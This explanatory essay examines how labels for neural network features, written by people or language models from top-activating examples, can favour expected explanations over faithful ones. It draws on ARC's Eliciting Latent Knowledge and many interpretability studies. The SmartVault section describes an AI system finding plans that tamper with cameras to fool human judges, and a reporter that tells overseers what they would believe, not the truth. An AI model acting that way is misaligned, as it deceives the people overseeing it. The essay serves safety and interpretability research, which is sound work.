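# How the labelling of neural network features selects for explanations that humans expect

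## Reporters, features and the labels people give them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks work on the inside. Researchers split a network's internal activity into parts, describe in words what each part stands for, and test whether the descriptions hold. The descriptions are written by people or by language models trained on human writing, and people are more likely to keep a description that makes sense to them than one that puzzles them. It is therefore unclear whether looking inside a model shows people what the model has learned or only what they already believed.

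A version of the question came up in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, before most current labelling methods existed. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report facts that it has inferred but that its human overseers cannot see. In its announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, ARC described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

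### The SmartVault and its two reporters

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond from thieves. It is full of sensors and machinery that a computer can operate. No person can work the machinery well enough to stop a skilled robber, so an AI system operates it. The system is built around a learned model, the predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge predicted videos, and the designers train another model to imitate their judgements. The system then searches for action sequences whose predicted videos look good.

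However, the video can look good even when the diamond is not safe. A long and complicated action sequence might swap the diamond for a fake, or interfere with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after the real one has gone. More cameras would help for a while, but ARC did not want to rely on them because a sufficiently capable system could find plans that fool those too. The predictor still has the information people need, because it must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation to predict correctly that a tampered camera will show a diamond. The predictor "knows" about the tampering only in this limited sense, which does not imply consciousness or intent.

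The designers could try to get at the information by adding a reporter, an extra output part that shares the predictor's internal computation and learns to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply correct answers only for easy cases, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. In the cases that matter most, the video fools them. The simplest plan is therefore to train the reporter on easy cases and hope that its answers are also honest in hard ones.

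ARC tests the plan on a simplified world in which the predictor and the human both use Bayes nets, which are networks of variables joined by arrows that show how they depend on each other. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what occupies that point. The human's net might have one variable for the location of the diamond, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". A direct translator is a reporter that computes the human's variable from the predictor's variables. It searches the points for the diamond and gives the matching answer. A human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and works out what a person would conclude from them. Christiano and colleagues describe the direct translator as filling in what the human *should* believe and the human simulator as filling in what the human *would* believe.

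Training may fail to distinguish the human simulator from the direct translator. Here *o* is what a person can observe in some situation, *p* is the predictor's internal state, *H*(*o*) is the person's answer and *T*(*p*) is the answer that a correct translation of the predictor's state yields. The training data come from people, so the target is always *H*(*o*). The human simulator outputs *H*(*o*) by construction, so it always matches the target. The direct translator outputs *T*(*p*), which equals *H*(*o*) wherever the predictor and the person are both right. If the training set contains only such situations, the two reporters give identical answers on every example and so have the same training loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Their answers differ only where *o* misleads people, and nobody can supply the right answer in those situations.

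If people answer one training example in a hundred wrongly, training favours the human simulator, because it copies their mistakes and the direct translator does not. ARC mostly sets this complication aside, since the problem arises even with perfect data.

Training would not necessarily produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues write that it is not obvious which reporter gradient descent, the standard training procedure, would find. Their research method works like a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for a conceivable world in which it fails. They reject the strategy if the breaker finds even one such world, which is a stricter standard than most empirical research applies to its methods.

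### Features and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers approach the same information from another side. Instead of training a part that answers questions, they look for the model's own variables.

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers and rewrites that list layer by layer. A single neuron contributes one number, and it is often hard to interpret because it responds to unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one neuron that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own direction, or mixture of many neurons. A feature is a neuron or direction that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. This definition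 relies on researchers' judgement because, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), the field still lacks a satisfying formal account of what a feature is.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that searches for such directions. It takes the model's activity *z*, a list of numbers, and computes from it a much longer list *h*, which holds one activity value for each feature in a learned dictionary. Values below zero become zero. The SAE then rebuilds the original activity by adding up the features' directions, each in proportion to its value in *h*. If *ẑ* is the rebuilt version, training in the basic design reduces

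‖*z* − *ẑ*‖² + α‖*h*‖₁

Here ‖*z* − *ẑ*‖² measures the reconstruction error, ‖*h*‖₁ is the sum of the feature activities, and α sets the strength of the penalty on that sum. A high α leaves few features active at any moment and makes the reconstruction worse. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model, researchers trained SAEs with dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 features, 8 and 32 times the length of the lists they encode.

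The formula does not refer to words, concepts or people. Training produces a set of numbered directions, and somebody has to supply their meanings afterwards. The designers hope that a sparse code will be easier to interpret than a dense one, though Sharkey and colleagues doubt that sparsity is a reliable stand-in for interpretability. They also point out that an SAE may have no small group of features for the concept a researcher wants. One possible reason is that the model does not use that concept, in which case the SAE is working as it should.

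The dictionary's reconstruction of the model's activity is also incomplete. When researchers at OpenAI replaced GPT-4's own activity with the output of a 16-million-feature dictionary, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, and even perfect labels for all the features would not explain that difference.

### From examples to a label

A label is a description of what a feature stands for. For example, Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that they called "sycophantic praise", which the phrase "a generous and gracious man" activates strongly. OpenAI's researchers used the label "humans have flaws" for a GPT-4 feature that is active on a sentence in which someone says their father was not perfect but loved them.

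To turn a numbered direction into a phrase of this kind, a researcher usually starts by running a large body of text through the model, recording the feature's activity on each passage and keeping the passages with the highest values, called the top-activating examples. A person then reads them and writes down what they seem to have in common. Dictionaries of this size have too many features for people to label them all, so a language model, called an explainer, often does it instead. To check the label, a scorer, also a language model, receives the label and a set of passages and predicts where the feature is active. The label gets a better grade the closer these predictions are to the recorded activity.

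Suppose a label is checked against two passages, a fawning letter to a king and a railway timetable. A scorer given the label "sycophantic praise" would predict high activity on the letter and none on the timetable, and the recorded activity may well match. But the label "compliments on somebody's character" would lead to the same predictions, and perhaps "old-fashioned courtesy" would too. To tell these labels apart, somebody has to think of other passages, such as a sincere compliment in plain modern English.

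Sharkey and colleagues describe the work as a cycle in which researchers decompose the network, describe its components, validate the descriptions, and go back when a description fails. They insist that a new description is a hypothesis, and criticize researchers in the field for commonly treating hypotheses as conclusions. They would also like a description to cover both what causes a component to become active and what effects follow. A label written from top-activating examples covers only the causes. To study the effects, researchers use interventions, in which they change the model's internal activity and observe what happens to its output. They can also compare a feature's direction with the words in the model's output vocabulary and list the closest matches. Shu and colleagues report that explanations built from outputs look more promising for understanding the text a model generates.

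SAEs are less central to the field than they were in 2024. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more directly useful problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explained that Anthropic's team no longer focused mainly on full decomposition into interpretable components and now preferred work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. SAEs remain in use, and Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them valuable and introduced a new variant. Any other method that ends in a verbal description also has to deal with the problem of deciding what a piece of internal activity means.

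### Microscope AI

Microscope AI is a proposed use of interpretability in which people learn from a model by studying it instead of deploying it, so the descriptions are the entire product. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, describes two steps. First, people train a predictive model on the data they want to understand, and check with transparency tools that the model does not carry out any optimisation of its own. Then they use the tools to find out what the model has learned about the data, and let that knowledge guide their decisions. The proposal is attractive for safety because people make the decisions and no powerful artificial agent acts in the world.

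Hubinger took the idea from Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. He had earlier given his own reading of Olah's thinking in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Olah contrasts the idea with the ordinary use of Google Translate, which gives the user a translation. A microscope would give the user access to the knowledge of languages that the program contains but never outputs. Olah thought microscopes would probably lose in competition with agents, but small-scale versions exist. Sharkey and colleagues mention two projects. One extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to top grandmasters. The other analysed an image network and found previously unknown visual traits of cells that help to predict which proteins immune cells produce.

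The labels matter so much because readers may have no way to check them. Somebody who reads both languages can catch a bad translation by comparing the two texts. With a microscope, there may be nothing to compare the description with, especially when it describes something people did not already know. Most of what is worth learning from a microscope is new in this way. If the wording leans towards what the reader expected, the reader gets back an old belief that now seems to be backed by a capable model.

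The difficulty could grow as models improve. According to Hubinger, Olah expects concepts inside models to become clearer up to roughly human-level performance, then stay sharp but become alien. Networks already use unfamiliar methods in some small cases. For example, one small network learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) with a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves. People would use ordinary carrying, and researchers understood the network's method only in retrospect.

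### How ARC saw interpretability

Christiano and colleagues discuss the connection to their own problem in a few paragraphs of their appendix on related work. Instead of training a reporter, they write, one could hope to read the predictor's latent knowledge directly from its internals. In a very simple case, a single neuron would represent whether there is a diamond in the room, and people could just look at that neuron. They then ask how complex interpretations will need to become, and how researchers, or the tools they build, decide which interpretations are correct.

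In the single-neuron case, people can fairly easily search the neurons by hand or train a reporter with a strong preference for simple answers. But ARC warns that the search might find a neuron that represents "human thinks there is a diamond", which behaves just like one that tracks the diamond as long as the humans are right. ARC suggests looking at how the neuron relates to other neurons, which might expose it.

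The hard cases are those in which a familiar human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the model's internals. The worst are those in which the function is more complex than the original predictor. ARC warns that in these cases a reporter can easily "make up" the structure that the researchers are looking for. A search over sufficiently complicated functions can construct a "diamond" variable from material that has little to do with diamonds. The variable passes the researchers' checks, and they wrongly conclude that the concept was in the predictor, when the function constructed it.

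ARC expects evaluators to check whether interpretations of different parts of the model are consistent, and to judge which interpretation's concepts are less likely to have been invented from scratch. In ARC's terms, such judgements amount to regularisers, which are additional criteria for choosing among candidates that fit the data equally well. One regulariser that ARC examined elsewhere penalises reporters that would work with many different predictors. A full definition of the evaluators' checks would be a plausible solution to the whole problem, and could serve as either a training objective or a recipe for automated interpretability. Without such a definition, it remains unclear whether existing ad hoc methods will carry over to more powerful models.

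For this reason ARC regards interpretability and the training of reporters as very closely related. It thinks the larger difference is in method. ARC wants a solution that works no matter how the predictor is built, while interpretability researchers study how existing models organise knowledge and try to scale up what they learn. The passage reports no experiments. ARC wrote it before anyone had applied SAEs to large language models, so its examples are neurons.

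### Selection, plausibility and faithfulness

Selection here means keeping some candidates over others by a criterion. Gradient descent favours reporters with a low loss. A labeller picks one phrase when several would fit the examples, a scorer grades some labels above others, and a researcher chooses which features to show in a paper. Selection can favour one kind of candidate without anyone intending it. The result depends largely on which candidates were available and how closely the criterion tracks what people care about. When the criterion cannot distinguish two candidates, as the training loss cannot distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, something else determines which one is kept, perhaps simplicity or what came to mind first.

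The easiest way for people to judge a label is by whether it convinces them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that this is the wrong test of truth. They call an explanation plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. They mention systems in which an added component, trained on justifications that people wrote, writes one for the model's decision. Its justifications will tend to sound right, but nothing in its training ties them to how the model decided.

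Their example of the danger is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads an explanation and believes it describes the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from the distinction that researchers should never measure faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation is. If people understood the model well enough to answer, they would not need the explanation. The test should not rely on the correct answers to the task either. An explanation has to account for a model's mistakes too, and a comparison with correct answers brings in human ideas of what the model ought to do.

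An explanation's usefulness doesn't prove that it is accurate either. They imagine a system that claims to highlight the words behind each decision, but actually highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Its users would soon do better at their task, because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, even though every claim the system made about the model's reasoning would be false.

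Jacovi and Goldberg were writing about explanations of single decisions. A feature label is a broader claim, because it describes what the feature responds to across all inputs, but their distinction between plausible and faithful explanations still applies. Sharkey and colleagues cite research on image models that identify fish by the fingers of the people holding them. A researcher might find a feature whose top-activating examples include many photographs of anglers holding fish, and label it "fish". The label would be plausible to anyone who looked at the photographs, but it would not be faithful if the feature responded to the fingers. A photograph of a fish in open water would reveal the mistake, but only if someone thought to include one.

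The scorer's check is a form of forward simulation, which Jacovi and Goldberg discuss. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation, but not the model, and tries to predict the model's decision. Testing these predictions comes closer to measuring faithfulness than asking readers whether they approve of the explanation. The results still depend on which inputs the testers choose and on how the person, or a language model replacing them, interprets the explanation.

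Jacovi and Goldberg did not think perfect faithfulness was attainable. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information, and there will always be an input on which the two differ. They therefore asked researchers to assess how faithful an explanation is, for which models and tasks, and on which kinds of input. Nobody has yet settled how to measure these degrees of faithfulness, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision-making directly, so they use indirect measures that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can change with the task and the model.

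## Naming a feature from the examples that activate it most

Most features are labelled from a short list of top-activating examples, drawn from one text collection and ranked by the feature's highest activity on any token. The procedure for image models is much the same. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes combining a feature's activity across the parts of each image into one score, then giving an explainer the images with the top *k* scores, sometimes with the inactive regions covered.

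What such a list can establish is limited. Let *D* be the text collection, *a*(*x*) the feature's activity on token *x*, and *t* the activity of the weakest example on the list. If every example is about coffee, the reader has learned that

for every *x* in *D*, if *a*(*x*) ≥ *t*, then *x* comes from a passage about coffee.

The list doesn't show that a label such as "coffee" describes every input on which the feature is active (every *x* with *a*(*x*) > 0, in *D* or anywhere else), although people usually read the label that way. It also doesn't show that the feature is active wherever coffee comes up, which people may also assume. The feature may respond to other things at lower activity, or stay inactive on much of the text about coffee, and in another collection something else might top the ranking.

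A label can be bad because the list of top examples is an unrepresentative sample of the feature's behaviour, which will mislead even a careful reader. Even when the sample is representative, the reader may see a familiar pattern in it that is not the one the feature responds to. Better sampling corrects an unrepresentative list, but it does much less for a reader who sees a topic in words that merely begin with the same letters.

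### Twenty tokens out of ten thousand

Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 tokens in a text collection, and a reader sees only the 20 with the highest activity. All 20 come from passages about nuclear weapons, so the reader labels the feature "nuclear weapons". However, such passages account for only the 500 tokens with the highest activity, and the other 9,500 come from reports of wars, sanctions and border disputes. The label fits all 20 tokens the reader saw but only 5% of those on which the feature is active. The reader cannot tell this from the list, which would look the same if the label fitted all 10,000 tokens.

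The reader would learn far more from 20 active tokens drawn at random than from the top 20. If only 5% of the feature's active tokens came from passages on nuclear weapons, a random sample of 20 would include about one of them, and the chance that all 20 came from such passages would be 0.05²⁰, or about one in 10²⁶. If all 20 random tokens fit the label, the reader could be 95% confident that it covered at least 86% of the feature's active tokens, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. The reader can't infer this from the top 20, because a passage's topic may be correlated with how strongly it activates the feature.

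The numbers are invented, but real features behave like this. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature whose strongest activations relate to nuclear weapons and whose weaker ones seem to relate to international conflict more broadly. Another feature activates most strongly on text about the Space Shuttle and more weakly on a mixture of spacecraft and unrelated text. According to the paper, it is common for the highest activations to have a clear focus and the lower ones to be noisier.

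The images that activate a neuron most may account for only a small part of its effect on the model. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each neuron's activity to zero in turn in ResNet-50, an image classifier, and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. On average, the 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for about 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% for about 31%. The top 0.2% therefore had more than seven times their proportional share, which partly supports the argument that strong activations matter most to the model and weak ones are mostly noise. But nearly all of the effect came from images that a labeller would never see. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activity and to dog-like animals at lower activity. These were ordinary neurons, and the effect of an SAE feature, which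 is inactive on most inputs, may be more concentrated.

### One neuron in several text collections

The choice of text collection can change a label completely. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of an early language model from Google. They ranked sentences from four collections by how strongly they activated single neurons in the last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages reported historical events and began with a date. Those from a collection of novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each of these three lists suggests a clear label, but the labels are unrelated.

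Annotators then read lists of ten sentences, which were either the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in BERT's internal space, or a random selection. They did not know whether a list held top sentences or random ones. Two people read each list, and both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons and 82% of the lists for random directions. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

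Bolukbasi and colleagues found evidence of both faults. On the sampling side, each collection covers a narrow range of English, and a simple classifier could identify which collection a sentence came from using BERT's activity. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the few sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble each other. This resemblance is real, but it is weak evidence of what the direction represents.

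Annotators saw patterns even in the random selections, where there was no feature to find, so some patterns came from the annotators themselves. Both annotators saw a pattern in 14% of these lists, and only one did in another 38%. Annotators also differed in how many patterns they found, from 0.56 per list for one to 1.6 for another.

The effect might be weaker for SAE features, which should be cleaner units than neurons. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text collection and the random draw of examples for SAE features in two language models. The labels stayed similar in wording by automatic measures, unlike those for neuron 221, but their accuracy in predicting activity was much less stable. On three of the four measures, the ten best-scoring features in one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best in another. The text collection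 also determined which features could be labelled. In the smaller model, 258 of the sampled features were active at least once on a broad mixture of text, but only 215 were on Wikipedia.

### Text that ought to activate the feature

Even a complete list of the passages that activate a feature would leave out similar passages that do not activate it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines sensitivity as the probability that a feature activates on texts similar to its activating examples. The paper's example is a feature for harmful requests. If its sensitivity is low, it activates on some harmful requests but not others, and someone who reads only the activating examples cannot tell that it misses the others.

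For each feature, they collected the ten passages that activated it most and sampled five more, favouring those with strong activation. They then had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, use these passages to write ten new texts of the same kind. The model did not see the feature's label, so a bad label could not affect the result. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

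They tested 2,061 features from a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. Most did well. But of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test of interpretability, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those on at most a fifth.

To check whether the new texts were just poor imitations, the researchers had people compare 62 of the texts that failed to activate a feature with that feature's activating examples. They mixed in genuine activating passages and unrelated texts without revealing which was which. People rated 79% of the failed texts and 83% of the genuine passages "indistinguishable" from the examples. So the pattern people saw in the examples was not quite the condition that activated the feature. More activating passages might not have helped them, because the missing information was in the texts that did not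 activate the feature.

Eighty-two out of 1,347 is only 6%, but the study excluded rare features and those that did not respond to shortened versions of their own examples. Together, these made up 79% of the features in the million-feature SAEs. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that excluding them may favour simple features.

Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption. Training an SAE to keep few features active can make a general "math" feature stay inactive whenever a more specific "algebra" feature is active. The label "math" then fits every example that activates the general feature, even though the feature doesn't activate on algebra.

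### Coffee, coffins and cups of poison

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested existing labels by writing their own inputs. They used SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with labels written by another language model, o4-mini. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" was active on "coffee shop" but also on "coffin", because it responded to the token "coff".

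An intervention supported this reading. The researchers gave the model the start of a sentence in which five people at a funeral lower something. The model normally went on to write about a coffin. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model used other words, such as "casket", instead of "coffin".

Both faults probably contributed. Coffee is a much more common subject than coffins, so the top-activating examples may have included few or no mentions of coffins. But every passage containing the word "coffee" also contains "coff", and the explainer, which is itself biased toward expected explanations, labelled the feature as the drink rather than the spelling. Similarly, a feature labelled as the word "Morocco" and related concepts also responded to "morsel" and "morals".

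Another feature, labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison. A feature labelled as being about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens, so the label can describe only a small part of its behaviour.

Ronge and colleagues also took five features from layer 18 whose labels all mentioned coffee, and wrote ten terms to fit each label. If the labels captured real differences, each set of terms should have activated its own feature most. This happened for only two of the five sets.

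The paper gives no failure rate, because its authors chose which features to examine. Some labels held up well. One coffee feature responded to passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and features for sadness and for "would have" constructions also matched their descriptions. The paper argues that even a few easily found failures matter if people want to rely on labels when safety is at stake.

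### Different readers, the same nine images

When several people describe a feature from the same evidence, any differences between their descriptions come from the readers. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, using SAE features from six image models. They showed participants nine images that strongly activate a feature, with heatmaps of the active regions, and a synthetic image that also activates it strongly. Participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

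The researchers distinguish three properties of the descriptions. Agreement is how similar in meaning independent descriptions of a feature are. Confidence is how sure people say they are of a description. Plausibility is how well a description matches the active regions of the nine images, as measured by a separate model that compares text with pictures. This is a narrower sense of plausibility than in Jacovi and Goldberg's work. People can agree on a mistaken description, and someone can be confident of a description that nobody else would give.

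Participants were most confident about features from DINOv2, a model that learned from images without human labels (3.68), but these features had the lowest agreement (0.433) and the second-lowest plausibility. ViT-B, a model of similar size that learned from labelled images, had slightly lower confidence (3.61) but the highest agreement (0.519). In a separate task, participants clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to be active. DINOv2 again scored lowest, with 71 on a scale where 50 is chance, while ViT-B scored 86. Participants' confidence that they understood a feature was therefore a poor guide to whether they did. However, the differences in confidence are small, and six models are too few to show how confidence and understanding are related in general.

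The plausibility score compares a description only with the top images, so it has the same weakness as the list. A description could match all nine images and miss everything the feature does at lower activity. The clicking task is a better test because it uses a new image.

Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in an older test. In that test, people study a feature's most and least activating images, then choose which of two new images activates it. Colin and colleagues replaced the most activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which should have reduced people's accuracy to chance. For ResNet-50, people still chose correctly 60% of the time, apparently because they could rule out the wrong image without knowing what the feature stood for.

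### What the feature does to the output

The inputs that activate a feature don't show how it affects the model's output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. When they amplified it, the model produced more language about war. Together, these observations suggest that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who saw only the activating sentences would probably have labelled the feature as something about business.

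They tested labels for about 12,000 features from four language models in two ways. In the input test, a language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the feature was more active, on average, on the first five. The output test used steering, which holds a feature at a high value while the model writes. The model continued openings such as "I think" while steered with the labelled feature, and then with each of two random features. A judge model read the label and picked which of the three sets of texts matched it, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

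Labels from top-activating examples usually did better than output-based labels on the input test and worse on the output test. The gaps were often large, up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Even a perfect account of the activating inputs leaves out the feature's effects, so the poor results on the output test can't be explained by an unrepresentative sample or a careless reader.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) had earlier provided similar evidence about labels that GPT-4 wrote from activating text. On most tasks, using these labels to choose which neurons to edit would have worked about as well as choosing neurons at random.

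### Wider samples and several labels

Including examples that activate the feature more weakly can make the list more representative. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compared ways of choosing examples for an SAE with 131,000 features. Labels scored significantly better when the examples came from the whole range of activation, or from several bands within it, than when they were only the strongest ones. Showing the explainer more examples soon stopped improving the labels.

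Some researchers now include examples from across the activation range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top-activating examples plus five from each quarter of the range. But a sample that looks broad can still come from the extreme end. *FADE* (2025) describes sampling from the top 1,000 passages to avoid outliers, but those passages are still the top 0.001% of the dataset.

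A wider sample would have shown that the label in the nuclear-weapons example was too narrow. But it cannot show what happens in other text collections or where a feature fails to activate, and the reader still has to summarize a more varied list in one phrase. Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to its whole range of activity. Their descriptions predicted the activity of image neurons much better than earlier ones.

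Researchers can also write several labels for each feature. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, collect 1,000 passages for a feature, sort them by similarity into five groups, and have a language model label each group. To grade a label, they generate texts that fit it and estimate the chance that such a text activates the feature more than a random text does, which would be about 0.5 for a useless label.

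For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five labels scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for an earlier method that writes one label. This comparison favours PRISM because the best label is chosen after scoring. The average over all five was 0.65. For SAE features in Gemma, even the best of the five scored 0.54, below the 0.62 of existing single labels, although the margins of error overlap.

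PRISM can separate different patterns among strong activations, but it also draws all its passages from the top 1% of activations. It always sorts them into five groups, so even a feature with one meaning gets five labels. Kopf and colleagues note that five labels may not cover a feature's most important concepts.

### Labels from outputs and from weights

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use two methods to write labels from a feature's outputs. One lists the output words closest to the feature's direction, and the other amplifies the feature and records which words become more or less likely. An explainer then turns the word list into a label. Combining this evidence with activating examples gave the best results overall, and on Gemma 2 it beat the best single method by 6 to 10 percentage points on both tests.

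The researchers also compared input and output labels by hand for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, for another 23% the output label was more general, and for the remaining 13% they had no clear relation. These differences suggest that a label can pass a test and still be incomplete.

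Researchers call a feature "dead" if nothing in their text collection activates it, so it has no top-activating examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts for 1,850 such features from their output words and output labels. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream, the running state that passes from layer to layer, but only 9% of those from the layers' internal processing blocks. Many of the features had seemed dead only because the collection did not contain the right text.

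These methods work poorly for features whose role is hard to put into words, such as tracking a token's position. They also don't fix the second fault, because the explainer still has to find a pattern in a list of words, as it would in a list of passages.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use no text collection. They compare a feature's input weights with the model's representations of input tokens to find which tokens should activate it, and its output weights with the output vocabulary to find which tokens it should promote. They count a feature as semantic if its ten strongest tokens are similar in both spelling and the model's representation, and if its influence is concentrated on few tokens.

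On the output side, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed, though the exact share depends on thresholds that the researchers set partly by inspection. They checked the result by removing features and comparing the effects. In 88% to 100% of the pairs they compared, removing a semantic feature changed the model's score for its strongest token more than removing a similar non-semantic feature did.

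Reading the weights avoids the problem of an unrepresentative sample, but it still depends on human expectations. Liu and Deng write that the spelling criterion reflects what humans expect, and one of the features that passed has "ex", "Ex" and "EX" among its strongest tokens, a string of letters much like "coff". The features that fail may still do something definite, such as directing the attention of the next layer, without standing for any recognisable group of words. A labeller working from top-activating examples would still be expected to describe these features in words.

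## What a language model adds when it writes the label

Ronge and colleagues' coffee feature responded to the letters "coff", but the explainer labelled it as the drink. Both descriptions fit most of the passages that a text collection is likely to supply, so something besides the passages must have settled the choice. One way to analyse it is to treat the explainer's task as inference. Let *L* be a possible label and *E* the examples that the explainer reads. By Bayes' rule,

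P(*L* | *E*) ∝ P(*E* | *L*) × P(*L*)

The first factor on the right is the label's fit, or how probable these examples would be if the label were true. The second is its prior, or how probable the label was before the explainer read any examples. A language model's prior comes mostly from text that people wrote. People write about coffee far more often than about words that begin with "coff", so a label about coffee has a higher prior.

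Explainers normally write a label word by word without calculating these quantities, so the formula is only an idealised account of the result. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes a system that calculates them explicitly. A language model proposes hypotheses in words, and the system reweights them by prior and fit. Adjusting the prior to match human judgements made the system better at predicting how people generalise and, on average, at learning the concepts. A human-like prior helped because the tasks came from experiments on human learners. Nobody chose the features of an SAE with a human learner in mind, so the same prior may mislead there. Reweighting also can't select a label that the language model never proposes.

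### How a prior can outweigh the evidence

In this invented example, an expected label has a fit of 0.02 and a prior of 0.1, and an unexpected label has a fit of 0.2 and a prior of 0.001. Multiplying fit by prior gives 0.002 and 0.0002, so the expected label scores ten times higher even though it fits the examples ten times worse. More evidence can reverse this, because each further batch of examples multiplies the two scores by 0.02 and 0.2 again, provided the batch is independent and each label fits it as well as it fit the first.

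| Batches read | Expected label | Unexpected label | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 100 to 1 for the expected label |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 10 to 1 for the expected label |
| 2 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | even |
| 3 | 0.0000008 | 0.000008 | 10 to 1 for the unexpected label |

The calculation depends on the batches being independent. Twenty top-activating passages that closely resemble each other may be worth little more than one.

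If the two labels fit every example equally well, the odds stay at 100 to 1 however many examples the explainer reads. The coffee feature may be an even worse case. Suppose that 95% of the "coff" tokens in a collection belong to the word "coffee". The chance that 20 random activating passages all mention coffee is 100% if the feature responds to coffee, and still 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, if it responds to "coff". A list in which every passage mentions coffee therefore favours the wrong label by nearly three to one, even before the prior is included. A single passage about a coffin would count heavily against "coffee", unless the explainer dismissed it as noise.

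Researchers may be able to measure such priors. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) reports that a model's outputs can be used to derive a stable estimate of its prior. The tests used synthetic tasks and benchmarks such as BBQ, which measures social bias, so what explainers expect of features is still unknown.

Another approach is to restrict the language an explainer can use. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaced free text with a structured notation that has building blocks for linguistic patterns as well as for meanings. The resulting labels were as accurate as free-text ones, and shorter and more consistent. Such a notation could make it easier to propose a label about spelling, but a language model still chooses which building block to use and could consistently choose the wrong one.

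### Three explainers and 16,384 features

If explainers have different priors, comparing their labels might reveal the influence of any one explainer's priors. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a visual tool for this comparison. It shows labels from three explainers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) beside a feature's activating examples, and gives each label three automated scores. The idea comes from qualitative research, where several people interpret the same material separately and researchers treat agreement between them as a sign of reliability.

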